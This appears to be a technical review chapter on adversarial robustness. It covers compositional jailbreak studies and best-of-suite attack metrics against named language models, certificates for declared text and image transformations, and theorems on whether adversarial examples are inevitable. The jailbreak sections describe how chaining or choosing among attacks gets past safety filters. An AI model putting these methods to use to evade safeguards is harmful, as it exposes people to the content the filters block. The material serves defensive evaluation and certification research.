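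Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, directly compared chained transformations with the individual ones. They formed all 132 ordered pairs of different transformations from a set of 12 and applied each pair to 520 harmful requests. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. A language model carried out every transformation, so the same pair could produce different texts from one run to the next.

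A pair counted as a success if it met two conditions. Traces of both steps had to remain in the final prompt, since otherwise the chain would really be a single transformation. The pair also had to beat the success rate of each step on its own:

> ASR(T₁ then T₂) > max(ASR(T₁), ASR(T₂)),

where ASR is the attack success rate. Between 5% and 14% of pairs met both conditions, depending on the model, which is roughly 7 to 18 of the 132. No pair consistently improved on its parts for all three models.

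Many pairs failed because one step destroyed the other. For example, when the first step disguised the text with altered characters, those characters interfered with the second step, and in most such pairs no prompt kept traces of both. Other pairs kept both steps and still achieved almost nothing. One transformation had success rates from 47% to 70% by itself. Combining it with a weak transformation often worked much better than the weak one alone, but these pairs still did worse than the strong one alone.

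Even the 5% to 14% may be too high. Bugnot and colleagues calculated a pair's success rate only on requests where both steps had survived, but calculated the single-step rates on all 520. The surviving requests could have been easier to attack. Any improvement also counted, however small, and many of the single-step rates were close to zero. But the study tried only two steps, in a fixed order, with no feedback from the target, so an attacker who searches for good combinations could find stronger ones.

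Timm and colleagues measured how much the choice of combination matters on newer models. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 attacks drawn at random from their grammar and 500 that an experienced attacker had built by hand. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 chosen by hand |
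|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of those an expert chose by hand. The expert concentrated on a few effective techniques, while the random combinations included some that had no effect or lowered the success rate.

Adding harmless tasks to a harmful request can also make a model's response fulfill that request less fully. Tian and Tandon (2026) found this effect in several models in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, and it grew as they added more tasks.

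Combining transformations often weakens an attack. But an attacker can discard the combinations that fail, so the average strength of all combinations is a poor measure of the danger.

### The best attack for each request

Suppose ten attacks each break a different tenth of all requests. Their average success rate is 10%, yet an attacker who tries all ten breaks every request. To capture this, one can count a request as broken if at least one attack in a collection succeeds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, call the result the best-of-suite success rate:

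> (1/|B|) × Σ max s(a, b), summed over the requests b,

where |B| is the number of requests, s(a, b) is 1 if attack a breaks request b and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over all attacks a.

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 ways of encoding requests as text or images, using 100 harmful requests and two open models that accept both, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. With the best of five filters in place, the average attack broke 17% of requests on the first model and 20% on the second. Counting every request that any of the 11 attacks broke, the totals were 66% and 82%. If the attacks had succeeded independently, the total for the first model would have been about 87% or more. The attacks therefore overlapped somewhat, but they still mostly broke different requests.

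The average success rate and the best-of-suite rate can move in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened semantic smoothing, a defence that paraphrases the prompt and takes a vote, eight of the 11 attacks became weaker. The average fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the best-of-suite rate rose from 81% to 83%. Both changes are well within the margin of error, so they don't prove that the stronger setting made the system less safe. But an evaluator could report the lower average as an improvement when an attacker who can choose among the attacks is no worse off.

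Different settings of a single attack can have the same effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested nine settings of PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, and 36 settings of an attack that teaches the target a letter code. The tests used 100 requests and small open models.

| Attack | Target | Average setting | Best single setting | At least one setting |
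|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Letter code | Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Letter code | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Letter code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Even the best single setting missed many requests that another setting broke. The last column is reliable only if the judge is accurate, because each extra attempt is another chance for a false success. If the judge wrongly reported a success in 1% of failed attempts, independently each time, it would report at least one false success for about 30% of the requests that failed all 36 attempts. False successes were probably rare here, since on Llama-3.1-8B the judge reported no successes in the 2,400 attempts made with 24 of the 36 settings.

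Some developers now publish both the share of individual attacks that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both figures for an automated search. For hacking, influence operations and general harmful content, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but repeated attempts eventually succeeded in most scenarios. For biological and chemical weapons, they succeeded in fewer than half.

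The best-of-suite rate also gives a tighter upper bound on worst-case robustness than the average does. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B behind the best filter, the average success rate of 17% gives an upper bound of 83%. For 66% of the requests, however, at least one of the 11 attacks succeeded, so worst-case robustness on that sample is at most 34%, and attacks outside the collection could lower it further.

### The set that a proof has to cover

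Composing transformations makes the perturbation set larger and changes its shape. Reversing the words or encoding the letters changes almost every token, so the resulting prompts fall far outside the few-token radius covered by certificates for small changes. A radius large enough to include them would also include unrelated prompts, many of them harmless ones that a filter should treat differently.

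Testing short chains also reveals little about longer ones, because the model receives only the final text. Even if every two-step chain fails, a third step may produce an input that works, or ruin one that worked before. A certifier therefore can't stop checking a chain just because its first steps look harmless. Cancellations reduce the work a little, because chains that produce the same text need only one check.

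A certifier also cannot ignore the weak attacks, which are the majority, and concentrate on the strong ones, because nobody knows in advance which are which. None of the 1,000 random attacks that Timm and colleagues tried on Claude Fable 5 was universal. If the judge made no mistakes, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of attacks drawn in the same way are universal. In a set of 10⁸ equally likely attacks, there could still be almost 300,000 universal ones, any of which would refute a certificate for the whole grammar.

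A grammar helps the certifier because a short list of rules can describe millions of inputs. A proof might use those rules to cover many inputs at once, for example by undoing every invertible step before a filter reads the text. This requires a fixed list of transformations with limited settings. If a step can run arbitrary code, the rules no longer exclude anything, and the proof has to cover every text the model can receive.

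## Certificates for a declared family of transformations

Re-encoding a 50-token request may change all 50 tokens, far more than a certificate that counts edits can usefully cover. But the attacker may have very few encodings to choose from. Shifting every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, for example, can change the text in only 25 ways. A proof can therefore cover the possible settings of a transformation instead of counting edits.

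A declared set can allow a large number of edits and still be easy to certify. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained a small network to tell whether a sequence of words begins and ends with the same word. The attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary, which for the longest sequences meant eight words out of ten. All 1,000 test sequences received a certificate, because the label depended only on the two words the attacker couldn't change and the network had learned to ignore the rest.

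### Edits with a limit on each

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, describe a set of text changes as a list:

> S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}

The attacker may use transformation Tᵢ up to δᵢ times. Each transformation specifies which pieces of text it applies to and what may replace them. Suppose one transformation deletes "the", another replaces "open" with "unlock" or "raise", and the attacker may use each at most once. Then "open the window" has six variants, counting the original.

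The pieces must not overlap, and every replacement applies to the original text, so one transformation can't act on the output of another. The order of the replacements therefore doesn't matter. This also excludes chains, such as translating a request and then encoding the translation, unless the whole chain is on the list as a single transformation.

The paper's training method, A3T, tries to make a network classify every variant correctly. A search may miss the worst variant, and interval bounds may overestimate the network's error on it, so A3T uses each method for different transformations. It searches through deletions and duplications, which are awkward to describe with intervals because they shift all the later words. For each text it finds, it bounds the network's error over a box containing all the allowed synonym replacements, then trains the network to reduce the largest bound.

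Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni tested networks trained with A3T on every variant of every test sentence, which amounts to a certificate for each sentence that passes, though A3T itself doesn't issue certificates. On SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the attacker could make up to two deletions of common words such as "the", two duplications and two synonym replacements. The share of sentences classified correctly on every variant rose from 42.4% with normal training to 59.8% with A3T, while ordinary accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.7%. On AG News, where the task is to assign news articles to one of four topics, the attacker could make up to two swaps of neighbouring characters and two typing errors. The share rose from 60.1% to 86.8%, but the edits had to fall within the first 35 characters to keep the number of variants manageable. Four deletions and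 one typing error anywhere in a text of 300 characters can produce more than 20 billion variants.

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents ARC, a later method that avoids listing the variants. An LSTM is a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each word. Variants that begin with the same words share the same early states, so ARC computes these only once. For each position in the original sentence and each combination of edits used so far, it also merges the possible states into one box, which gives an interval for each number in the state. If a number is between 1 and 2 for some variants and between 10 and 12 for others, its merged interval runs from 1 to 12. If every state in the final box leads to the right label, then every variant gets the right label.

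This is sound, but it is incomplete because the box also contains values, such as 5, that no variant produces. The cost can be seen on SST2, where Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni compared the certificates with a full enumeration:

| Edits allowed | Ordinary accuracy | Correct on every variant | Certified by ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 deletions, 2 synonyms | 82.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| 2 duplications, 2 synonyms | 80.2% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
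| 2 deletions, 2 duplications | 82.6% | 74.6% | 69.4% |

These networks had been trained with ARC's own bounds. A normally trained LSTM labelled every variant correctly for 68.9% of sentences under the first set of edits, but ARC could certify only 4.6%, so it failed to prove most of that network's robustness. On the longer IMDB film reviews, a network trained with ARC was certified on 71.0% of reviews against up to two synonym replacements.

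### Transformations that merge into one

For images, the transformations in a declared family usually have continuous settings, such as an angle or a change in brightness, so nobody can list them all. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, apply randomised smoothing to the settings instead of the pixels. Their method works most directly for what they call resolvable transformations. Write φ(x, α) for image x transformed with setting α. The transformation is resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with a combined setting:

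> φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ(α, β)),

where the function γ also has to be smooth and must not give two values of β the same result. Brightness is the simplest case. Adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3, so γ(α, β) = α + β.

To certify brightness, the smoothed classifier takes a vote over many copies of the image with random brightness changes. An attacker who brightens the image only shifts the centre of the distribution of these changes, so the proof by Cohen and colleagues still applies, now in one dimension. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the winning label needs a true vote share of about 91% for the certificate to cover every brightness change up to 0.4. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.4 moves the image a distance of about 155, while the pixel certificates on ImageNet had radii of 3 or less.

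Some compositions are resolvable too. Suppose one step adds b to every pixel and then multiplies the result by a contrast factor eᵏ. Doing this with settings (k₁, b₁) and then with (k₂, b₂) gives

> e^(k₁+k₂) × (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) b₂),

which is one step of the same kind. The settings no longer simply add up, because the first contrast change affects how much the second brightness change counts, and the proof needs an extra bound to deal with this. Li, Rimanic and colleagues also prove a certificate for the composition of Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast and shifting the image sideways or up and down.

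Rotation isn't resolvable. Turning an image moves its pixels off the grid, so the software has to fill each grid point with an average of its neighbours, a process called interpolation. Turning an image by 15° twice therefore gives a slightly different picture from turning it by 30° once. The solution is to combine two kinds of proof:

1. Choose a large number of angles in the range and rotate the image by each.
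2. For each rotated image, calculate an ordinary certified radius with pixel noise.
3. Prove that the image at any angle in between is closer to one of the chosen images than the smallest of these radii.

For the last step, Li, Rimanic and colleagues measure the differences at a finer set of angles and calculate a limit on how fast the image can change between them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they used 556 angles. Each angle can require up to 10,000 noisy copies, so one image could require over five million runs of the network, although their procedure stops early when the outcome is clear.

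Certified accuracy is the share of test images that get the right label and a certificate. On 500 ImageNet photographs, with at most a 0.1% chance of error in each certificate, the results were:

| Transformation | Range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% |
| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% |
| Brightness, contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% |
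| Blur, shift, brightness, contrast | squared radius up to 10, up to 10 pixels, ±20% each | 32.8% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% |
| Rotation, brightness | ±30°, ±20% | 26.8% |

The results for composed transformations are the strongest evidence that composition alone doesn't rule out a certificate. An undefended network with 74.4% ordinary accuracy got every image wrong when an adaptive attacker chose the brightness and contrast. The smoothed classifier classified 68.4% of images correctly under the same attack. For 61.4% of images, apart from a small chance of error, no brightness and contrast settings in the range could make it misclassify the image.

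Two later methods extend the list. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, deal with transformations that have no convenient formula, such as zoom blur and pixelation. They train a second network to imitate the transformation, give this network a structure that is easy to analyse, and add noise to one of its inner layers as well as to the settings. If the imitation differs from the real transformation by less than ε, the radius for the real one is at least

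> R × (1 − Aε),

where R is the radius for the imitation and A depends on the imitating network. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 44.6% for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur. The theorem needs ε to be a true upper limit. If someone estimates it from sample images, the certificate becomes an estimate too.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) handles any composition of resolvable transformations with one numerical procedure. The procedure bounds how quickly the vote share of the right label can fall as the attacker's settings change, and adds up the possible losses along a path from the untouched image to the attacker's settings. If the share can't fall below one half anywhere on the path, every setting on it is certified. The procedure approximates these bounds from samples, so they carry a numerical error. Korzh and colleagues found that the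 curves barely changed once they used enough samples, which suggests that the error is small but doesn't make the bounds rigorous.

### The price of each extra step

Composition is expensive even when the proof goes through. With enumeration, the number of chains to check multiplies with every step. ARC avoids this growth, but its bounds become looser. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni took one network and raised the number of duplications and the number of synonym replacements together:

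| Limit on each edit | Correct on every variant | Certified by ARC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 61.9% | 49.5% |
| 4 | too many to check | 45.0% |
| 5 | too many to check | 41.7% |

The gap between the columns grows from 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points over the first three rows, so most of the lost certificates are due to the method rather than the network misclassifying sentences. Still, a certificate at the last limit can cover about 10¹⁰ variants of a sentence, and certifying the whole test set took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

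Smoothing has a different problem, since each transformation in the family adds its own noise and the network has to handle all of it at once. In the ImageNet tests of Korzh and colleagues, certified accuracy was 68% for contrast factors between 0.6 and 1.4, and 49% for shifts of up to 56 pixels. For the two together it was 9%, even with narrower ranges of 0.8 to 1.2 for contrast and up to 25 pixels for shifts. They report that the right label often got less than half the votes, too few for the proof to apply. Certified accuracy was much higher for brightness and shifts together, at 46%, so the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the combination.

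The order of the steps affects what a certificate covers. For example, an attack might change brightness by up to 0.4 and scale contrast by a factor from 0.6 to 1.4. If the brightness change comes first, the contrast step scales it too, so it can reach 0.56 at a factor of 1.4 but only 0.24 at a factor of 0.6. If the brightness change comes last, it can reach 0.4 whatever the factor. Neither order produces all the images the other can, so a certificate against an attacker who may choose the order must cover both sets.

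### Certifying the toy grammar

The toy grammar of Swap, Reverse and Fill is small enough to certify by hand. It allows 12 chains of one or two steps. Applied to "open the window", they produce these ten texts, counting the original:

- open the window
- epon tho windew
- window the open
- please open the window
- windew tho epon
- please epon tho windew
- please window the open
- ploaso epon tho windew
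- window the open please
- please please open the window

Suppose a filter reads the first five words of a text and flags it if one of them is "window" or "windew". It flags all ten texts, so it has a certificate for this sentence at depth two. The enumeration treats each order of the transformations as a separate chain, so the certificate covers every order.

The certificate fails at depth three because applying Fill three times puts three copies of "please" at the front and pushes "window" into sixth place, which the filter doesn't check.

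A filter that reads the whole text provably has no such weakness, however many steps the attacker takes. The original sentence contains "window". Swap turns "window" into "windew" and back, while Reverse and Fill leave every existing word intact, so the text always contains one of the two words. A property that every step preserves is called an invariant, and *Regular Model Checking Upside-Down* (2022) builds a general approach to verification on invariants. Finding a useful invariant can be difficult because one may not exist or may be too complex to check.

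### From a fixed number of steps to any number

For many text transformations, how far a program can automate such proofs depends on whether the number of steps is limited.

A finite-state transducer is a machine that reads a text once from left to right and writes another text as it goes. Its only memory is which of a fixed number of internal states it is in. Swap needs one state, because it treats each letter the same way wherever it occurs. Fill needs two, one for writing "please" and one for copying the rest. Such a machine can't perform Reverse on arbitrarily long texts, because it would have to store the entire text before writing the first word.

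Two transducers applied in sequence are equivalent to a single transducer that runs both at once and feeds the output of the first into the second. If each handles one symbol at a time, the combined machine needs at most one state for every pair of states in the originals. Repeating this gives a finite-state machine for any fixed number of steps, and *On (Omega-)Regular Model Checking* (2008) works with successive powers of a transducer in this way. The number of states can grow quickly, and combining six transducers with ten states each may require a million.

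If the filter is also finite-state, as a list of banned words is, a program can decide whether any chain of the given length gets any text from a finite-state set past the filter. This can prove robustness even when the set contains infinitely many requests, which enumeration can't do.

With unlimited repetition, this is no longer possible in general. *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification* (2010) studies whether applying a transducer repeatedly can ever turn a text from a given starting set into one from a given set of bad texts. The usual method computes every reachable text, and this computation may never end.

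No method can answer the question in every case. *Regular Model Checking with Regular Relations* (2019) proves this using two-counter machines, which are simple programs that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, check whether a counter is zero and jump to another instruction. These programs can compute anything a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they halt.

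The proof encodes the current instruction and the values of both counters as a text. A transducer reads the instruction and produces the text for the next step, so applying it repeatedly runs the program. If the bad texts are those showing the final instruction, deciding whether the attacker can reach one means deciding whether the program halts.

This result, like Rice's theorem about the behaviour of programs, rules out a method that works for every case. Proofs for particular cases still hold, such as the one for the toy filter that reads the whole text.

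The construction also needs texts that can grow, because the counters have no upper limit. *Algorithmic metatheorems for decidable LTL model checking over infinite systems* (2009) notes that if a transducer preserves length and the starting set is finite, only finitely many texts are reachable and the question becomes decidable. Even when the transducer preserves length, questions about starting texts of every length can remain undecidable. *Regular Model Checking with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* (2025) proves this for the question of whether every possible run must eventually reach a given set.

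A deployed language model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, so the obstacle to certifying it is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability.

### Off the list

None of these certificates holds if the attacker uses a transformation or setting that isn't on the list. The ImageNet certificates for rotations of up to 30° don't cover 31°, and a certificate for synonyms doesn't cover a paraphrase of the whole sentence. For models that handle both images and text, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the list easier to write by using words to describe the changes, but someone still has to choose the descriptions.

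Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, try to do without a list of transformations. For each image, they find the 500 most similar ones in the training data, work out the directions in which these differ, and add noise only in those directions. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions where similar images vary most. In recognising smiles in photographs, certified accuracy at one noise setting was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The two methods certify regions of different shapes and sizes, so these figures don't show which classifier would better resist a given attack.

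This method has two gaps as protection against an attacker. The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 directions, while an image has many thousands, so an attacker can leave the region by changing a few pixels in some other direction. The proof also assumes that the classifier keeps the noise chosen to fit the original image. A deployed classifier receives only the altered image, and if it chose its noise from that image's neighbours, it would be a different classifier from the one in the proof.

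There is much less evidence for large language models than for images. ARC depends on the step-by-step structure of LSTMs, which are far smaller and simpler than current language models. Recent work on text still includes new methods for word substitution alone, such as *S-GBT* (2026). Smoothing treats the model as a black box, so in principle it works for models of any size, but *CluCERT* (2025) notes that large-scale certification takes a lot of compute because the language model must be run repeatedly.

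A filter built on a large model can still have a certificate for a narrow family of transformations. One example is the encoding that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. These shifts add, as brightness changes do, so a shift of 3 followed by a shift of 5 is a shift of 8, wrapping around after 26. The filter can undo each of the 26 possible shifts, check all the resulting texts, and block the input if any of them looks harmful. Shifting the input then only changes the order in which the filter checks these texts. As long as the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, every harmful request it detects in plain form has a certificate against every shift, including repeated shifts.

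The proof holds whatever model does the checking, and it covers attacks that change every letter of the request. It requires 26 checks per input, each of which could raise a false alarm. If the attacker may also reverse the order of the words, the filter needs 52 checks. If the attacker may replace the alphabet according to any table, there are far too many tables to undo one by one.

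## The argument that adversarial examples are inevitable

Even the best certificates for photographs leave many inputs uncovered, and theorems from 2018 onwards suggest that better methods could not fully close this gap. According to these theorems, every possible classifier in a space with enough dimensions has adversarial examples close to most of its inputs, so no certificate could cover those inputs. The theorems are correct, but real images and prompts may not satisfy their assumptions.

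### Why nearly every point is near a boundary

A random point on a globe has about a 55% chance of being in the northern hemisphere or within 0.1 radians of it (about 640 kilometres on Earth). On a sphere in 100 dimensions, the chance is about 84%, and in 1,000 dimensions it is 99.9%.

This is because the squares of a point's coordinates on the sphere must add up to 1, so with n coordinates, a typical one is only about 1/√n in size. The northern hemisphere contains the points where one particular coordinate is positive. In 1,000 dimensions, that coordinate is about −0.03 for a typical southern point, so a short step is enough to cross the equator.

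The argument relies on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set that takes up a non-negligible share of the volume. The proof for the sphere uses an isoperimetric inequality, which shows that, of all sets covering half the sphere, a hemisphere has the least volume within a given distance of it.

Reaching a smaller set takes only a slightly longer step. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound that applies to the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It implies that at least 95% of points in the cube lie within 2.5 of any set that fills a thousandth of it. This holds for any number of pixels, even though the cube's longest diagonal grows from 55 for colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels to 388 for those of 224 by 224.

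### The theorem for images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turned this geometry into a theorem about classifiers. It makes three assumptions:

- The images of each class c follow a probability density over the cube, and the density never exceeds some number U. A class that spreads evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one that spreads evenly over a tenth of it has U = 10.
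- The classifier gives every point of the cube a label.
- The points that it labels c fill at most half of the cube. At most one class can fail this condition.

Now draw a random image from class c. With probability at least

> 1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

either the classifier mislabels it, or some image within distance ε of it gets a different label. (The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected.)

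In the proof, the points with labels other than c fill at least half of the cube, so almost every point lies within ε of one of them. The images of class c that are safe from attack must all lie in the small volume that remains. The first assumption limits the density of the class to U, so the probability that an image from the class falls in that volume is at most U times the volume.

Suppose there are ten classes, each spread evenly over its own tenth of the cube, so that U = 10. For ε = 1, the formula gives 93% as the minimum share of images that are vulnerable, so at most 7% could have a certified radius of 1 or more, whatever the classifier and certification method. For ε = 2, all but about three images in a million are vulnerable. These changes are small, since two random points of the cube are about 23 apart for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The result holds even if the classifier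 is perfect on unaltered images.

### Must the data be spread out?

The theorem depends heavily on U, which can be very large for real images. A 32-by-32-pixel image in three colours has 3,072 values. If a class used only 99.8% of the range of each value, it would fill about 0.2% of the cube. U would then be at least 469, and for ε = 1 the formula would give a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

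Existing certificates show that at least some classes of photographs are far from evenly spread. Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label at radius 3.0 for 12% of ImageNet photographs. This is compatible with the theorem only if at least one class has a peak density more than four trillion times that of an even spread.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that something like this has to be true whenever a robust classifier exists. Suppose a classifier is correct on all but a share δ of the data, even when an attacker moves each input by up to ε. Then for at least one class, there is a set that contains a share 1 − δ of that class but has a volume of at most

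> C × e^(−nε),

where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume of the region to which the classifier assigns that label. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure causes the most trouble when data are spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localised" instead.

Localised classes can still be impossible to tell apart, for example when they all occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that most of each class lies more than 2ε away from the sets that contain the others. Under both conditions, a robust classifier exists. It assigns each class's label to that class's set and to every point within ε of it, except in some overlaps, which reduce accuracy only slightly.

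They also give an example on the sphere. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its density rises without limit towards P, so that all distances from P between 0 and 0.1 are equally likely. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A classifier that draws the boundary at distance 0.1 classifies every point correctly. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 succeeds against the outermost tenth of class 1 and, in high dimensions, against almost none of class 2. Adding dimensions doesn't make class 1 more vulnerable. The sphere version of the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues still applies, but its bound gives no guarantee because U is infinite.

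Shafahi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. If images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, adding a little random noise to each image thickens the surface, and the theorem can be applied to the thickened data. But the noise would have to spread the data a great deal before the bound guaranteed anything.

### Do more pixels make attacks easier?

Shafahi and colleagues also proved that resolution by itself doesn't affect the limits on robustness. For example, the handwritten digits in MNIST, which are 28 by 28 pixels, can be enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical ones. Every classifier for the small images is vulnerable to changes of size ε if and only if every classifier for the large ones is vulnerable to changes of size bε. The distances grow only because the larger images have more pixels to add up. The content of the images matters more. Digits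 enlarged to 3,136 pixels were much harder to attack than the photographs in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values and vary far more.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both localisation and resolution on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that the classifier had to match to the program that made them. To measure localisation, they fitted the smallest box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For the seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, the average box had a volume of about e^(−2.91n), with n = 27,648, which is a decimal point followed by roughly 35,000 zeros. A box around a sample can miss parts of the class, and most of the images were altered copies of others, made to provide enough data for the calculation. But the estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the theorem to give a meaningful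 guarantee. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, where the seed classes are least localised, the bound would give a guarantee only for attacks that change a typical pixel value by half its full range.

Attacks nevertheless needed smaller changes per pixel as the resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without defences, and measured the change needed to fool each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at each resolution. Changes per value are converted to brightness levels out of 255, and the total distance is calculated from them.

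| Task | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | Total distance, 64 × 64 | Total distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The total distance, which is what the theorems are about, rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. It would have risen by a factor of 6.25 if the networks had kept pace with the resolution, as the theorem about enlarged digits allows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall comes from the geometry of the data or from how the networks are built. The inevitability theorem can't explain the shortfall, because it guarantees nothing for data this localised.

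### Must the classifier answer everywhere?

The theorem also assumes that every point of the cube gets a label, even though most points look like television static. A classifier that could answer "don't know" might reserve its real labels for a small part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues accept that this would avoid the theorem, but point out that an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

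This kind of damage is much less serious for a filter that screens prompts, because the filter can block any prompt it can't classify. An attacker then gains nothing by turning a harmful prompt into one the filter can't classify. However, the filter also blocks users' harmless prompts when they are too unusual to classify.

A theorem about finite sets of images makes this more precise. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) represent every possible image as a point in a network, and link two images if they differ in a single entry. The argument works for any strings of symbols, including prompts. Take any set that contains at most half of all strings of length n. The share of its members that stay inside the set under every change of up to c√n + 2 symbols is less than

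> 2e^(−2c²).

For texts of 400 tokens and c = 1.5, this means 32 changed tokens and a share of about 2.2%. If a filter blocks at most half of all possible texts of this length, an attacker can get at least 97% of the blocked texts past it by replacing 32 or fewer tokens in each.

This result is less damaging to filters than it sounds, because almost all sequences of 400 random tokens are gibberish. The 97% could consist entirely of gibberish, with every harmful request a person might write among the remaining texts. A filter can also block gibberish by default, as filters that reject statistically unnatural text try to do. It then blocks far more than half of all texts, and the theorem applies to the texts it lets through. Nearly all of those are within 32 tokens of a blocked text, which doesn't help an attacker get a harmful request past the filter.

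### Is the distance the right one?

The theorems measure an attack by its distance from the original, and their strength depends heavily on how that distance is defined. Many studies of images limit the largest change to any single value, for example to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Under this measure, the cube's geometry does not force most images to be vulnerable. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, the sharpest version of the bound by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees only that about 6% of images are vulnerable to such a change. A classifier that just checks whether one pixel is brighter than half matches this figure exactly, because only images where that pixel is within 8 levels of the middle are at risk.

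A small distance also doesn't guarantee that a change is unimportant. Dai and Gifford's theorem applies to every way of sorting images, so it must apply to human vision. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels each image on a screen, or leaves it unlabelled if it looks meaningless. Most possible images look like static, so more than half would stay unlabelled. The theorem then implies that small changes can turn most of the labelled images into unlabelled ones.

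Dai and Gifford's explanation is that small changes can alter what an image shows. They show that a line drawing laid over a photograph, or even over static, adds a recognisable parachute while changing only a tiny fraction of the pixels. For a picture 224 pixels wide, c = 1.5 corresponds to 338 changed pixels out of 50,176, enough for a simple sketch. A classifier should change its answer when someone draws a parachute on a picture, so some of the "adversarial examples" that the theorem guarantees deserve a different label.

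Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that asking whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance metric. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that real images are not uniformly distributed on a sphere and that human perception doesn't follow these metrics exactly.

### A robust classifier may exist and be hard to find

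If robust classifiers can exist for real images, why has nobody trained a very good one? Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible explanations:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. There is enough data, but the computation takes too long.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

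They argue against the second explanation. Suppose the learner has a finite list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. The number of training examples needed to find a robust one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates needs a number of examples proportional to 1,000. The learner picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors when someone attacks the training examples. But checking that many candidates one by one could take longer than the age of the universe.

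To show that the third explanation is possible, Bubeck and colleagues construct a task with two classes that a linear rule can separate. A classifier that resists large changes also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, which include most of the usual training methods, cannot efficiently learn a classifier that resists even small changes. The number of averages they need grows exponentially with the dimension.

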